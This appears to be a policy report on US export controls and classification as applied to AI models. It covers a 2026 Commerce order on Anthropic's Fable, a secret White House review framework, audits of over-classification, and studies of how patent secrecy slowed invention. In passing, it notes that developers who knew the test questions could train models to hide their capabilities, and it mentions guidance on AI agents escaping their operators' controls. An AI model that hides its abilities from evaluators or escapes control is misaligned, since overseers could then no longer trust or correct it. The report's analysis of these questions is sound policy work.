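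In January 2026, the US House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) authority over foreign remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. The bill is modest evidence of that, since legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt about existing law. An earlier bill, which the American Action Forum describes in *AI Export Controls*, would have let BIS control exports of AI systems themselves.

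One of the weaker arguments against the order is the Harvard essay's suggestion that Fable might escape control as widely disseminated software. Millions of people used Fable, but that did not make its technology public, because they did not receive a copy of the software and Anthropic had not published the weights.

Under the law as of June 2026, the critics had the stronger case about customers, but the government had the stronger case about employees with access to the weights. No court decided either point. Legion, a US legal-technology company with Canadian developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, saying that losing Fable had caused "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded the powers Congress gave it, and that Fable and its outputs were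 exempt informational materials under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported that Legion dropped the case after Commerce withdrew the order.

Anthropic never sued over the export order, although it had lost the most. HSF Kramer suggests that negotiating may have worked better than litigation would have. This is probably true for a company that loses customers every day, but it means Commerce can use a doubtful power repeatedly without a court examining it. In the patent secrecy disputes of the 1970s, the government likewise withdrew its orders before a judge could rule.

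### The undisclosed framework

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the industry preview.

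There are good reasons to keep some of the testing secret. If developers know the test questions, they can train a model to pass or to hide what it can do. The questions might also show foreign governments which attacks the United States fears most, or include software flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Publishing an exact threshold would let a developer stop just below it.

De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and that some technical details should stay classified, but she objects to keeping the trigger for review secret. Export rules on encryption and computer hardware have long used public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. She wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that subject a model to review, so that a developer can predict before training ends whether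 its model will be reviewed.

The encryption precedent is of limited help because no measure of a model's ability to attack networks is as simple as counting the bits in a key. A public description such as "can break into a defended network without human help" would leave room for argument about how well defended the network was and how often the model has to succeed. De Mooy proposes using a public measure, such as training compute, only to decide which models the government tests, and then judging danger by the test results. This would still miss some dangerous small models, but developers would know whether their models would be tested.

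Her other proposals do not depend on measuring capability. She would set a time limit for reviews and let the developer release the model if the government missed it. The government would also give developers written reasons for its decisions, let them appeal, and publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed and what it decided. The arguments for secrecy are strong for the tests, weaker for the threshold, and very weak for the procedure, because none of these measures would reveal a test question.

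Secrecy also matters more if the framework is not voluntary in practice. HSF Kramer argues that the threat of sudden export controls makes refusal risky for developers. But cooperation did not protect Anthropic, which had given the government access to Fable before release and still received the June letter. De Mooy also cites a report that, soon after the executive order, the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to stop publishing its assessments. If the report is accurate, the public has lost a source of evaluation results.

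### Where matters stood in December 2026

The Trump administration had still not released the framework as of 13 October, according to the latest clear report, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026). On 16 October, the NSA and two other agencies issued related guidance, which lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents break out of their operators' controls (National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, 2026).

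By then the White House had added a second voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a one-page accord that commits them to internal controls, audits and outside evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and aim for a board-level review by the end of January. The reported commitments neither include publishing the framework nor restrict what a company may disclose.

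Congress was closer to acting on chips than on models. In December its leaders attached three export bills to the annual defence package, which had not yet passed. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that all three concern AI chips or the machines that make them. The three did not include the Remote Access Security Act or the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a broader bill that, according to De Mooy, would require audits and security tests of powerful models.

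The June order was no longer in force and Legion's lawsuit was over. But Commerce had not given up the power it claimed and could send another letter to Anthropic or any other developer.

### Testing a model for nuclear secrets

The case for classified testing is strongest for nuclear weapons, because uncleared staff may be unable to judge a model's bomb design and cleared experts are not allowed to comment on it. An AI laboratory therefore cannot properly test its model's knowledge of bomb design, though it can test whether the model refuses questions about it.

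In 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the US nuclear stockpile. The agency's specialists questioned Claude models in a classified setting, where they could compare the answers with real weapons data.

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the US National Nuclear Security Administration had built a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The aim is to answer a student who asks how reactors work but refuse someone looking for weapon designs. The agency supplied a list of warning signs that it could share with staff who had no clearance. Anthropic used the list to generate artificial test conversations and reported 96% accuracy in preliminary trials.

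This shows that the government can pass on useful guidance without revealing the secret behind it. But the 96% figure, which the company reported about its own product, measures how well the program sorts conversations, not whether Claude can produce a workable design. Officials can classify what the government's testers found on that question, so the public has to trust the company and the government.

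The nuclear example only partly supports a secret cyber benchmark. For decades the government has held most of the knowledge needed to judge a bomb design, but many private researchers can judge a computer attack at least as well as officials can. Anthropic and Amazon could disagree about Fable's flaws because both had staff who understood them.

### China's export list

China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export is a standing public rule that covers some private algorithms, because it lists technologies by subject, regardless of who owns them. In August 2020 the ministries of commerce and science added several kinds of AI, including speech recognition and technology that recommends personalised content by analysing data. At the time, the first Trump administration was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the US operations of its video app TikTok. Observers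 widely saw the addition of recommendation technology as a way for Beijing to control any sale of TikTok's algorithm, and ByteDance said it would follow the new rules.

A company that wants to transfer a restricted technology abroad needs official approval before it starts serious negotiations, and then a licence once it has signed a contract. Officials can therefore stop a deal before the foreign buyer learns much about the technology.

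The catalogue resembles a content rule because it applies to a subject without a prior decision about a particular company's code. It is much narrower than born secrecy, since it restricts only transfers abroad and leaves companies free to use and share the technology within China. It has not stopped Chinese developers from publishing the weights of many of their strongest language models. US developers have no equivalent list, which may give them more freedom but also gives them less warning, as Anthropic found.

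### The four items under US export law

The same laboratory would find export law easier to apply than the secrecy statutes to its weights file, training memo, attack report and weapon transcript, though the answers depend on what it wants to do with each item. The table assumes that the Commerce Department has not sent the laboratory a letter and that the recipient is not in an embargoed country or on a list of barred users.

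| Item | Sharing it privately with a foreign person | Publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights file | Usually no licence, since Commerce no longer enforces ECCN 4E091 | Takes the file outside the regulations |
| Training memo | Usually no licence, because no list entry covers general AI training methods | Takes the memo outside the regulations |
| Attack report | No licence for the general finding; perhaps one for technical details that help to build intrusion software | Takes unclassified content outside the regulations |
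| Weapon transcript | Energy and State Department rules apply instead of Commerce's, and the Atomic Energy Act may forbid it | Does not release any Restricted Data |

The attack report needs the most care. Commerce's list has an entry for technology used to develop intrusion software, meaning tools that defeat a computer's defences. The entry has an exception for reporting a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it. If the report contains only the fact that the model completed an attack, the entry probably doesn't cover it, but the laboratory should check before sending a foreign colleague a report that includes the model's working method for getting past a particular defence.

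Commerce could change the first two rows immediately by sending an is-informed letter. Of the two, control of the training memo would be easier to defend in court, although Commerce has so far shown more interest in models. The memo is information for developing software, which is close to the ordinary meaning of "technology" in the regulations. A foreign engineer who reads it learns what it says, so Commerce would not have to stretch the meaning of "export", as it did with Fable. Commerce would still have to explain why one company's training method was essential to national security, and it would probably lose control of the memo if the laboratory published it before the letter arrived.

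## What audits find about over-classification

If Congress let officials classify AI research, the research would enter a system that its own overseers have criticised for decades. Several officials have estimated that half or more of what the US government classifies does not need to be secret. Auditors of classified documents also find many errors, but most are labelling errors, which are not evidence for or against the officials' estimates.

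### Where the large estimates come from

In the 1990s Congress set up a commission on government secrecy under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. Its *Report of the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy* (1997) recommended a law to govern classification. According to Government Executive's *Panel* (1997), the commission found that leaks had become "almost routine" and that federal secrets were "whatever anyone with a stamp decides to stamp secret". It concluded that the government would protect its important secrets better if it kept fewer secrets.

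The commission examined how the system worked, but the percentages people quote are officials' impressions. Blanton (2016), who runs a private archive of declassified records and wants Congress to legislate, traced some of them for Congress in *National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today*. Some insiders put the over-classified share at 5 to 10%. Rodney McDaniel, a senior official on President Reagan's National Security Council staff, thought only 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets, which would make the over-classified share 90%.

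The estimate of about half became prominent at a House subcommittee hearing in August 2004. Carol Haave, a deputy under secretary of defense, suggested that figure when a member pressed her. J. William Leonard, who then directed ISOO, the office that oversees classification, thought the share was even higher. However, he was including information that met the criteria for classification but that he thought officials should have left unclassified.

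Moynihan's foreword to the commission's report quotes a similar impression from Senator John Kerry in 1993. Kerry had served on a committee that read thousands of documents about American prisoners and missing soldiers, and he thought that no more than a couple of hundred pages still mattered. He added that, more often than not, officials had classified the documents or kept them classified to hide negative political information. His first remark concerns only what was still sensitive in 1993. In the second, he accuses officials of misusing classification, but "more often than not" is his impression rather than a count.

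These figures deserve some weight because the people who gave them had read a lot of classified material, and Haave and Leonard were criticising a system they helped to run. But none of the figures comes from a random sample, people remember absurd secrets better than ordinary ones, and a range from 5% to 90% is too wide to predict how much AI research officials would classify needlessly. The Public Interest Declassification Board made over-classification a priority for 2025, but its report on that year contains no estimate of how common it is.

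### What reviewers found in the documents

The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 ordered inspectors general, agencies' internal watchdogs, to evaluate every agency with power to make original classification decisions in 2013 and again in 2016. According to a Defense Department review reposted by The Black Vault (2016), they had to check whether the agency followed the classification rules and identify practices that might cause persistent misclassification.

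The inspectors general had no generally accepted definition of over-classification. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* explains that the Defense Department's inspector general therefore mainly examined how officials classified documents, and paid less attention to what they classified and why.

The table compares three of these evaluations with the latest inspections by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO). The Defense figure comes from the same Federation article, and the Justice figures come from Courthouse News. The figures for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) come from the Federation of American Scientists' *IG Finds Classification Program at EPA Full of Errors*. The last two rows come from ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

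| Reviewer | Sample | What counted as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense inspector general, 2013 | Defense Department documents | Faulty markings or citations of authority | 70% had discrepancies |
| Justice inspector general, 2013 | 141 documents | Faulty markings, such as who classified the document or which source it drew on | 357 errors |
| EPA inspector general | Two originally classified documents | Wrong classification level for some portions; wrongly copied numbers | Both had errors |
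| ISOO, fiscal 2024 | 161 documents at five agencies | Missing source lists; wrong duration, classifier or source | 34% had errors or discrepancies |
| ISOO, fiscal 2024 | Nine classification guides | Missing or inadequate required elements | Eight were deficient |

Most of these errors do not show that a document should have been public. In ISOO's sample, the most common fault was citing "multiple sources" without listing them. A document's markings can be right or wrong regardless of whether its contents need protection. A wrong duration is more relevant to over-classification because it can keep information secret for too long. ISOO's inspectors also look for documents classified at too high or too low a level, but the 34% figure combines every kind of fault.

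The samples are also a poor guide to the government as a whole. The EPA had made only eight original classification decisions since 2002. Four of the five agencies in ISOO's sample mainly used information that other agencies had classified, and the inspectors struggled to find documents to check. One agency had reported creating hundreds of documents, but most were email replies and forwards.

ISOO's review of classification guides may be more informative than its document checks. A guide tells staff which information to classify, at what level and for how long, so one bad entry can affect every document that relies on it. An auditor who compares a document with its guide will find no error if the employee correctly followed a bad instruction. Three of the nine guides ISOO reviewed gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the reader.

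A clean audit has the same weakness. The intelligence community's inspector general found no violations at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and recommended only "refinement", according to Federal News Network's *I. Charles McCullough III, Intelligence Community Inspector General* (2015). This is good evidence that the office followed its procedures, but those procedures might still protect too much information.

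Error rates do not measure harm to research either, and the audits do not cover private discoveries. In fiscal 2024, ISOO took custody of possibly classified records from three outside organisations and one individual, but it did so to safeguard government information, not to check whether the government had wrongly restricted anyone's own ideas.

### How often the appeals panel releases documents

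The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel offers a more direct test, because it decides whether particular documents must stay secret. A member of the public can appeal to it after an agency refuses to declassify a document and then rejects an internal appeal. The panel's members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives and the main intelligence and security offices, so they have no obvious reason to favour disclosure.

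In fiscal 2024 the panel decided 14 such appeals, covering 33 documents. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, it released 20 documents in full and 6 in part, so at least part of 79% of them became public, and kept 7 entirely secret. The fully released documents, however, made up only 140 of the 436 pages.

The 79% can't be applied to all classified material, because people choose which documents to request and which refusals to appeal, and many of the records are old. For example, the panel released in full a set of papers on US involvement in Laos in 1961. Officials may have had good reason to keep those papers secret at the time, even if agencies later held on to them for too long. The figure is better evidence that agencies refuse to release documents that other officials consider safe.

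The panel is also slow. In fiscal 2024, it had about 1,200 appeals waiting and received 34 new ones. It decided 14 and closed another 44 that were invalid or withdrawn. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take about 50 years.

### Nuclear secrets and the opposite error

The Energy Department and its predecessors have repeatedly reviewed their files of Restricted Data, and later checks also found releases of information that should have stayed secret.

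According to Quist, reviewers in the largest early review, from 1971 to 1978, examined about 2.78 million documents and declassified 52% of them. This is the closest there is to a count supporting the claim that half of all secrets are unnecessary, but it covers only nuclear files, most of them inactive. Many of the declassified documents may also have deserved protection when officials first classified them.

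At Los Alamos in early 1973, about 25 people reviewed 388,092 documents in 33 days, or roughly 470 per person per day. They declassified 234,315 of them without the usual second review. In 1978 a member of the public found one of the declassified documents in the laboratory's open library, and it reportedly contained significant information about weapon design.

Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, later concluded that 6% of the documents declassified at Los Alamos in 1973 should have stayed secret, which implies at least 14,000 mistakes. The Energy Department estimated the error rate for the whole programme at 1 to 3%, or about 15,000 to 44,000 documents. In 1979 it decided that staff should treat all the released documents as classified until someone had checked them.

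The department tried again after the Cold War with its Openness Initiative, which began in December 1993 and set up large document reviews. Most documents needed two reviewers before release. In a separate Fundamental Review, the department asked roughly 50 people which nuclear subjects still needed secrecy. This review examined whether the rules themselves covered too much, which audits of markings do not examine.

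The Fundamental Review led the department to declassify many subjects. The review group also recommended ending the born-secret rule and letting the Energy Secretary designate what counts as Restricted Data, while protecting 137 especially sensitive topics more strictly. Congress left the born-secret rule in place. Quist, a classification specialist, thought the group had produced few real statements of policy and that the department had released some information without adequate further study.

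Other agencies were meanwhile declassifying old records in bulk to meet a deadline set by President Clinton in 1995. They released some sets of files after checking only a sample, and missed nuclear information mixed in with other papers. In 1998 Congress required a page-by-page search unless a set of records was highly unlikely to contain nuclear information.

In 1999 the Energy Department checked 948,000 pages that other agencies had already released. It found Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data on 14,890 of them, about 1.6%. Later audits of about 184 million publicly available pages at the National Archives found 654 documents released by mistake. The difference is so large that mistakes were probably much rarer in the later set, even though counting documents instead of pages makes the second rate look lower. Both figures combine Restricted Data with Formerly Restricted Data,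 so they do not show how many of the mistakes revealed weapon designs.

Quist argues that large reviews cannot avoid such errors at a reasonable cost. A paper about reactors may contain an unnecessary detail about weapons that a reactor specialist may not recognise, and some secrets are apparent only to an expert who can infer them. Reviewers of AI research would face the same problem. A paper on making training cheaper might include a test result that reveals how to attack a network, and a specialist in training methods could easily miss it.

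### Why officials classify too much

An official who releases a real secret can set off headlines and an investigation, and may lose their job or go to prison. Obama's order also allows agencies to discipline people who improperly classify information, but needless secrecy is much harder to detect because nobody outside the government may ever learn that a harmless document exists. When employees write a new document from classified sources, copying the old markings is also quicker and safer than asking whether they are still necessary.

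Employees can challenge a classification, but few cases reach the appeals panel. In fiscal 2024 it received one, from someone with access to information at the National Security Agency. The panel upheld the agency's decision but told it to mark more precisely which parts were classified.

Harper, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, wants Congress to fine senior leaders of agencies that habitually over-classify and pay employees who bring successful challenges. Officials may resist this. The Federation of American Scientists' *IG Says Homeland Security Secrecy Program is in Good Shape* reports that 90 of 100 classifiers at the Department of Homeland Security feared that incentives would lead to unnecessary challenges. Their concern is plausible, but the department had not tried such a scheme. Paying only for successful challenges would also remove much of the reason to bring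 weak ones.

Caution can still be rational, because an official can release a withheld document later but cannot reliably recall a released one. Suppose that publication has a 1% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 10 units, so secrecy is worthwhile if it does less harm than that, even though publication would probably do none. An auditor who sees no harm after a release therefore cannot conclude that the official was wrong to hesitate.

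But this defence works only if the official weighs the disadvantages of secrecy, most of which fall on other people. An official who ignores them will classify almost anything that has some chance of causing harm. The defence also assumes that someone will review the decision later, which is doubtful when the appeals panel has a 50-year backlog. Secrecy can do irreversible damage too. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 concluded that agencies had contributed to them by hoarding intelligence.

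In 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, considered this trade-off for nuclear research. According to Quist, they thought close control of much scientific information might make sense if war was likely within five or ten years. But they warned that over about twenty years it could weaken the country disastrously, because the country's strength would depend on open scientific work.

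The Moynihan Commission's *Rethinking Classification* supports a similar compromise, in which officials stop trying to avoid every risk and concentrate on the secrets whose loss would do the most damage. For an AI laboratory, this would favour strict protection for a dangerous model's weights, since nobody can recall copies once they spread. The case for keeping a training method secret is weaker if competitors are likely to discover it soon, because secrecy would delay them only briefly while still stopping other researchers from building on the method.

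## What studies show about the effects on research

Audits of classified documents cannot measure how much research secrecy prevents, but economists have come closer by studying patent secrecy orders. When the government lifts an order, the patent becomes public, so researchers can see what the government hid and for how long. Two studies treat these orders as natural experiments, in which a rule applies to some people but not to others who are otherwise similar. Other researchers have surveyed scientists or counted papers after the government imposed other kinds of restrictions. There is very little direct evidence about AI.

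### Patent secrecy in the Second World War

In July 1940 Congress allowed the patent office to order inventions into secrecy if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies the more than 11,000 orders that followed, about one for every 25 patents filed during the war. The share was much higher in some fields. Among the applications from 1939 to 1945 that eventually became patents, the office had ordered secrecy for 45% of those in cryptography and 38% of those in radar.

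The programme ended abruptly on 30 November 1945, when the patent office cancelled nearly all the remaining orders. An invention filed in 1940 could therefore have stayed secret for five years, but one filed in mid-1945 for only a few months. Gross identified about three-quarters of the orders from archives and left out the atomic bomb project's patents, which the government exempted from the mass cancellation.

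He first looked at whether firms that received many secrecy orders continued to patent in the same fields. The main comparison is between heavily and lightly affected firms, because it covers only those that had patented in a field before 1940 and received at least one order there. Having all of its wartime applications in a field sealed, rather than none, reduced the chance that a firm patented there by 27 percentage points in 1946–50 and by about 25 points in 1956–60. These estimates imply that a firm with half its applications sealed was about 13 points less likely to patent in the field after the war than one with almost none sealed.

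The effect was concentrated in firms with few pre-war patents. For firms with fewer than 20, the estimated reduction in 1946–50 was 67 points. For larger firms it was 22 points, which could be due to chance. Gross found no clear effect on contractors of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency that ran much of the government's wartime research, perhaps because they had a customer for their secret work.

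Among firms as a whole, the heavily affected ones were not already leaving their fields in the late 1930s, which supports his interpretation. However, small firms that later received many orders had already become 27 points less likely to patent between the early and late 1930s, compared with lightly affected small firms. This difference could be due to chance, but part of the 67-point reduction may continue a decline that began before the orders.

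A firm that stops patenting may still be inventing and relying on trade secrets. Gross thinks research declined, because large firms would be more likely to switch to trade secrets, and the drop in patenting appeared mainly in small ones. This inference is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect. Even if research did not decline, other inventors lost access to the inventions that firms stopped patenting.

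Secrecy also seems to have kept some products off the market. Gross searched five catalogues from Du Pont, the largest US chemical manufacturer, for 572 word stems for chemical compounds and processes that first appeared in wartime patent titles. About 10% of the stems from patents that officials had never reviewed for secrecy appeared in a given catalogue. Almost none of the stems from secret patents appeared in the 1944 or 1946 catalogues, but there was no clear difference between the two groups in 1949 or 1955–56. The study covers one company, and other firms may have sold products that did the same job.

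### The missing follow-on inventions

Gross measured how secrecy affected other inventors by counting how often later patents cited the secret ones. Patent examiners added most citations at the time, so a citation shows that two inventions were technically close but does not prove that the later inventor had read the earlier patent.

Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so comparing secret patents directly with open ones would be misleading. Secret patents eventually received more than 1.5 times as many citations as others from the same field and year. Gross therefore measured the gap between secret and open patents in each filing year and examined how that gap changed as the period of secrecy got shorter.

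Across all patents he found no clear change. But among inventors without wartime research contracts, the gap in the chance of receiving at least one citation moved by 13 percentage points in favour of the secret patents between 1940 and 1945, meaning that secret patents were more likely to be cited if they had been secret only briefly. Patents that officials reviewed but left open showed no such pattern, which suggests that secrecy caused the difference, not military interest in the subject. Contractors' patents were unaffected. The government sometimes let contractors share secret inventions with military suppliers, so their work may have reached the people most likely to build on it.

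Inventions that stayed secret longer received fewer citations from patents filed three or four years later, but the difference faded for patents filed after that. Gross concludes that a generation of follow-on inventions was lost, but that later inventors did not permanently forget the technology.

The patent office began printing citations only in February 1947, so he could not see earlier follow-on inventions. There is little sign that officials became more selective as the war went on, which would make the later secret patents look more influential for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Reviewers sealed about 25% of the applications they examined in 1941 and 40% in 1945, which suggests that their standards loosened, if they changed at all.

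### Whether secrecy kept the technology hidden

Gross also tested whether the orders achieved their purpose. He identified 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of patents filed between 1940 and 1945, nearly 100 of them in secret patents. He traced their use in the full text of open patents and in Google's collection of scanned books. Until 1945, writers used the words from secret patents no differently from the other new words. Then use of the words from secret patents jumped and stayed higher for at least ten years. In the books, words from patents that officials had reviewed but left open showed no such jump.

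This is good evidence that the technology stayed out of public view during the war, but not that the orders kept it from enemy governments, since a spy who obtained a secret design would not have published it. Other wartime restrictions ended at about the same time as the secrecy orders, so the orders may not be the only reason the technology stayed out of public view.

A secrecy order that kept a radar design from German engineers also kept it from most American engineers who might have improved it. Gross did not put a value on the security gained, so his results cannot show whether it outweighed the harm to invention. He also could not establish the programme's effect on invention as a whole. The fields with the most secrecy grew quickly both before and after the war, which suggests that the total loss may have been limited, but he had no suitable unaffected group to compare them with.

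### Secrecy orders since 1951

de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied peacetime orders under the Invention Secrecy Act. They found 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that the government had kept secret and later released.

Other patents cannot cite an invention while it is secret, so the researchers counted citations to the older, public patents that secret inventions built on. They compared these with citations to similar patents where the inventions that built on them had not been secret. For example, a secret antenna design might build on an older, public antenna patent. If the new design had been public, it might have drawn other inventors to the subject, and some of them would have cited the older patent.

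The study matched secret and public successors by technical field and application year. It then matched the older patents by field, year, whether the owner was American or foreign, and the exact number of citations received before the secrecy order. The main comparison covered 505 older patents whose successors stayed secret for more than three years and 1,244 whose successors were public.

The table shows the shortfall in follow-on inventions while the orders were in force and over the whole period up to five years after publication. Each figure for similar text is the estimated effect divided by the sample average, the same calculation de Rassenfosse and colleagues used for citations.

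| Measure of follow-on inventions | Shortfall during the order | Shortfall up to five years after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, main estimate | 41% | 45% |
| Citations, orders of at least six years | 43% | 48% |
| Citations, model designed for count data | 29% | 33% |
| Citations, stricter matching | 50% | 55% |
| Patents with similar text | 24% | 28% |
| Patents with very similar text | 53% | 52% |

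The headline figure of about 40% is slightly too high as a comparison with public inventions. It is the effect divided by the average for the whole sample, which includes the patents that secrecy affected. Dividing by the average for the comparison group gives about 36%, which is still large. The effect is in the same direction in all six rows.

The gap in citations remained after the secret inventions were released. In the five years after publication, the older patents with secret successors gained an average of 1.34 citations, while those in the comparison group gained an average of 2.51.

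The researchers also tested orders that lasted less than a year. At the time, the patent office published nothing until it granted a patent, which typically took almost two years, so a short order hid nothing that would otherwise have been public. As expected, these orders had no detectable effect. This makes it less likely that patents on military subjects simply attract fewer citations, but it does not rule that out, because the inventions that officials kept secret for six years may have been more specialised than those they released within months.

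Another possible explanation is that inventors in sensitive fields stopped filing patents, or received secrecy orders themselves, so their inventions were not counted. De Rassenfosse and colleagues could not observe inventions that nobody tried to patent. But citations also fell by more than a third in fields where no patent in their data had received an order. Citations from firms without Defense Department research contracts fell by well over half, compared with about a quarter for contractors. Firms that rarely dealt with the military had less reason to hide their inventions, so these results support the view that fewer inventions were made.

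The effect also depended on distance. The researchers found no clear effect on citations from organisations within 500 kilometres of the older patent's owner, but a substantial one on citations from those further away. Nearby inventors may work on similar problems and share knowledge in other ways, while distant ones depend more on published documents.

### Where the patent studies agree and differ

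Both studies found that secrecy reduced follow-on invention, and that it harmed inventors with government research contracts less. Their agreement is more persuasive because they covered different periods and made different comparisons. Gross compared longer with shorter secrecy, while de Rassenfosse and colleagues compared secrecy with publication.

The two studies differ on recovery. In the wartime data, the shortfall faded in later patents, but in the data on later secrecy orders, it remained five years after the secrecy ended. One possible reason is that the wartime release was a public event that made thousands of inventions available to growing industries such as electronics. The later orders ended one at a time, so a competitor might not have noticed when a four-year-old invention became public. Neither study tests this explanation.

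Both studies also leave out the inventions that the government never released, which may be the most sensitive. They measure what happens when the government silences people who wanted to patent their work, and de Rassenfosse and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to inventors who choose secrecy.

### Research on dangerous pathogens

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, Congress tightened the rules on dangerous pathogens. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred certain people from possessing them, and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 required laboratories to register and their staff to pass security checks. These laws controlled who could hold the organisms, but scientists could still publish their results.

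Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, compared research on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after the laws. By most measures the field grew after 2002. Scientists published more papers each year, more people wrote them, and newcomers continued to join. More organisations took part, and they collaborated more with one another. International work may have fared worse. A news item from CMU Portugal, a programme linked to the researchers' university, mentions new restrictions on collaboration with other countries (*Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act*).

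The research also became much more expensive. *Pathogen Security*, a later article on the rules, gives the study's figures for papers per million dollars of funding, including those for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover. The last column is calculated from these figures.

| Organism | Covered by the rules | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
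|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | No | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues summarised this as a two- to fivefold increase in cost. Some of the increase would probably have happened anyway, because papers on the unregulated bacterium also became more expensive. Relative to that bacterium, the cost per paper rose about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

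Even these smaller figures cannot be attributed entirely to the rules. Government funding for bioterrorism research grew quickly after 2001. Some of the money would have gone on buildings and equipment that led to no papers for years, and a field that suddenly receives far more money may have to spend it on weaker projects. Ordinary research on *Klebsiella* did not have the same funding boom. *Pathogen Security* also points out that the study did not account for the kind of research scientists were doing.

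Anyone who looked only at the number of papers would have concluded that the rules did no harm. Publication counts for AI could be misleading in the same way, because if investment grows fast enough, the number of papers can rise even while a secrecy rule stops many researchers from publishing.

### Scientists with ties to China

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to combat Chinese espionage. According to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*, prosecutors charged about two dozen academic scientists, most of them of Chinese origin, and several years of investigations disrupted careers even when prosecutions failed. The department ended the programme in February 2022.

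This policy targeted people and their ties to China rather than any subject matter, so a chemist with a Chinese partner might have had reason to worry while a colleague doing the same research without one did not. The policy is therefore weak evidence about the effects of a content rule, but it shows how researchers react when they cannot tell what will bring an investigation.

Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 tenured or tenure-track scientists of Chinese descent at US universities. Many were afraid or anxious, and some were considering whether to leave the country or stop applying for federal grants. The researchers also used the addresses on published papers to track where scientists worked, and found a steady increase in moves from the United States back to China.

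Scientists who felt strongly may have been more likely to answer the survey, and some who consider leaving may stay. The record of moves does not rely on survey answers, but better pay and facilities in China could also have attracted scientists home.

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* offers a firmer test of whether fear affected scientists' output, because it compares what they published and doesn't rely on their accounts of their own motives. It shows that after the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began investigations, scientists who had previously collaborated with China published fewer papers in the life sciences, and their work had less impact.

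The researchers also interviewed 12 scientists, most of whom had collaborated with China or planned to. Most of the 12 said the investigations had harmed their research, and they were generally reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Two had lost NIH funding for several years. Their lost output was a direct effect of the investigations rather than a chilling effect, and a fall in publications includes both effects.

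The China evidence is relevant to AI despite the difference in targets. A rule that classified AI methods would formally restrict subjects, but it would also sort researchers by nationality, because the government normally gives security clearances only to citizens. Export law already distinguishes between foreign and American engineers, and under classification a foreign engineer might lose access to work that an American colleague could continue after a background check.

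### Direct evidence from AI research

There appears to be no published survey or count of AI researchers who abandoned or withheld work in 2025 or 2026 because of legal risk. Such cases may have gone unreported, since a company has little reason to announce that its lawyers stopped a paper.

The clearest case of a government order affecting foreign AI staff is the June 2026 licence requirement for Anthropic's models, which covered the company's own foreign employees. There is no public record of how many people lost access or which projects they had to stop. The order was also in force too briefly to have a clear effect on publications, which usually take months to prepare. Any work that Anthropic stopped to comply would be a direct effect of the order. Evidence of a chilling effect would be, for example, foreign engineers at other companies later avoiding work on powerful models because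 they expected similar orders.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation was reportedly told to stop publishing its assessments, but it is a government body, so this is not evidence that private researchers censored themselves.

Security specialists expect stronger secrecy to slow AI research. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) describe five levels of protection for the methods and know-how behind AI systems. They think the first two would impose very little burden. The third adds measures such as formal rules for labelling data and programmes to detect disloyal staff. At the top two levels, a company might have to put researchers in isolated facilities, vet them to government standards, and restrict their travel and communication.

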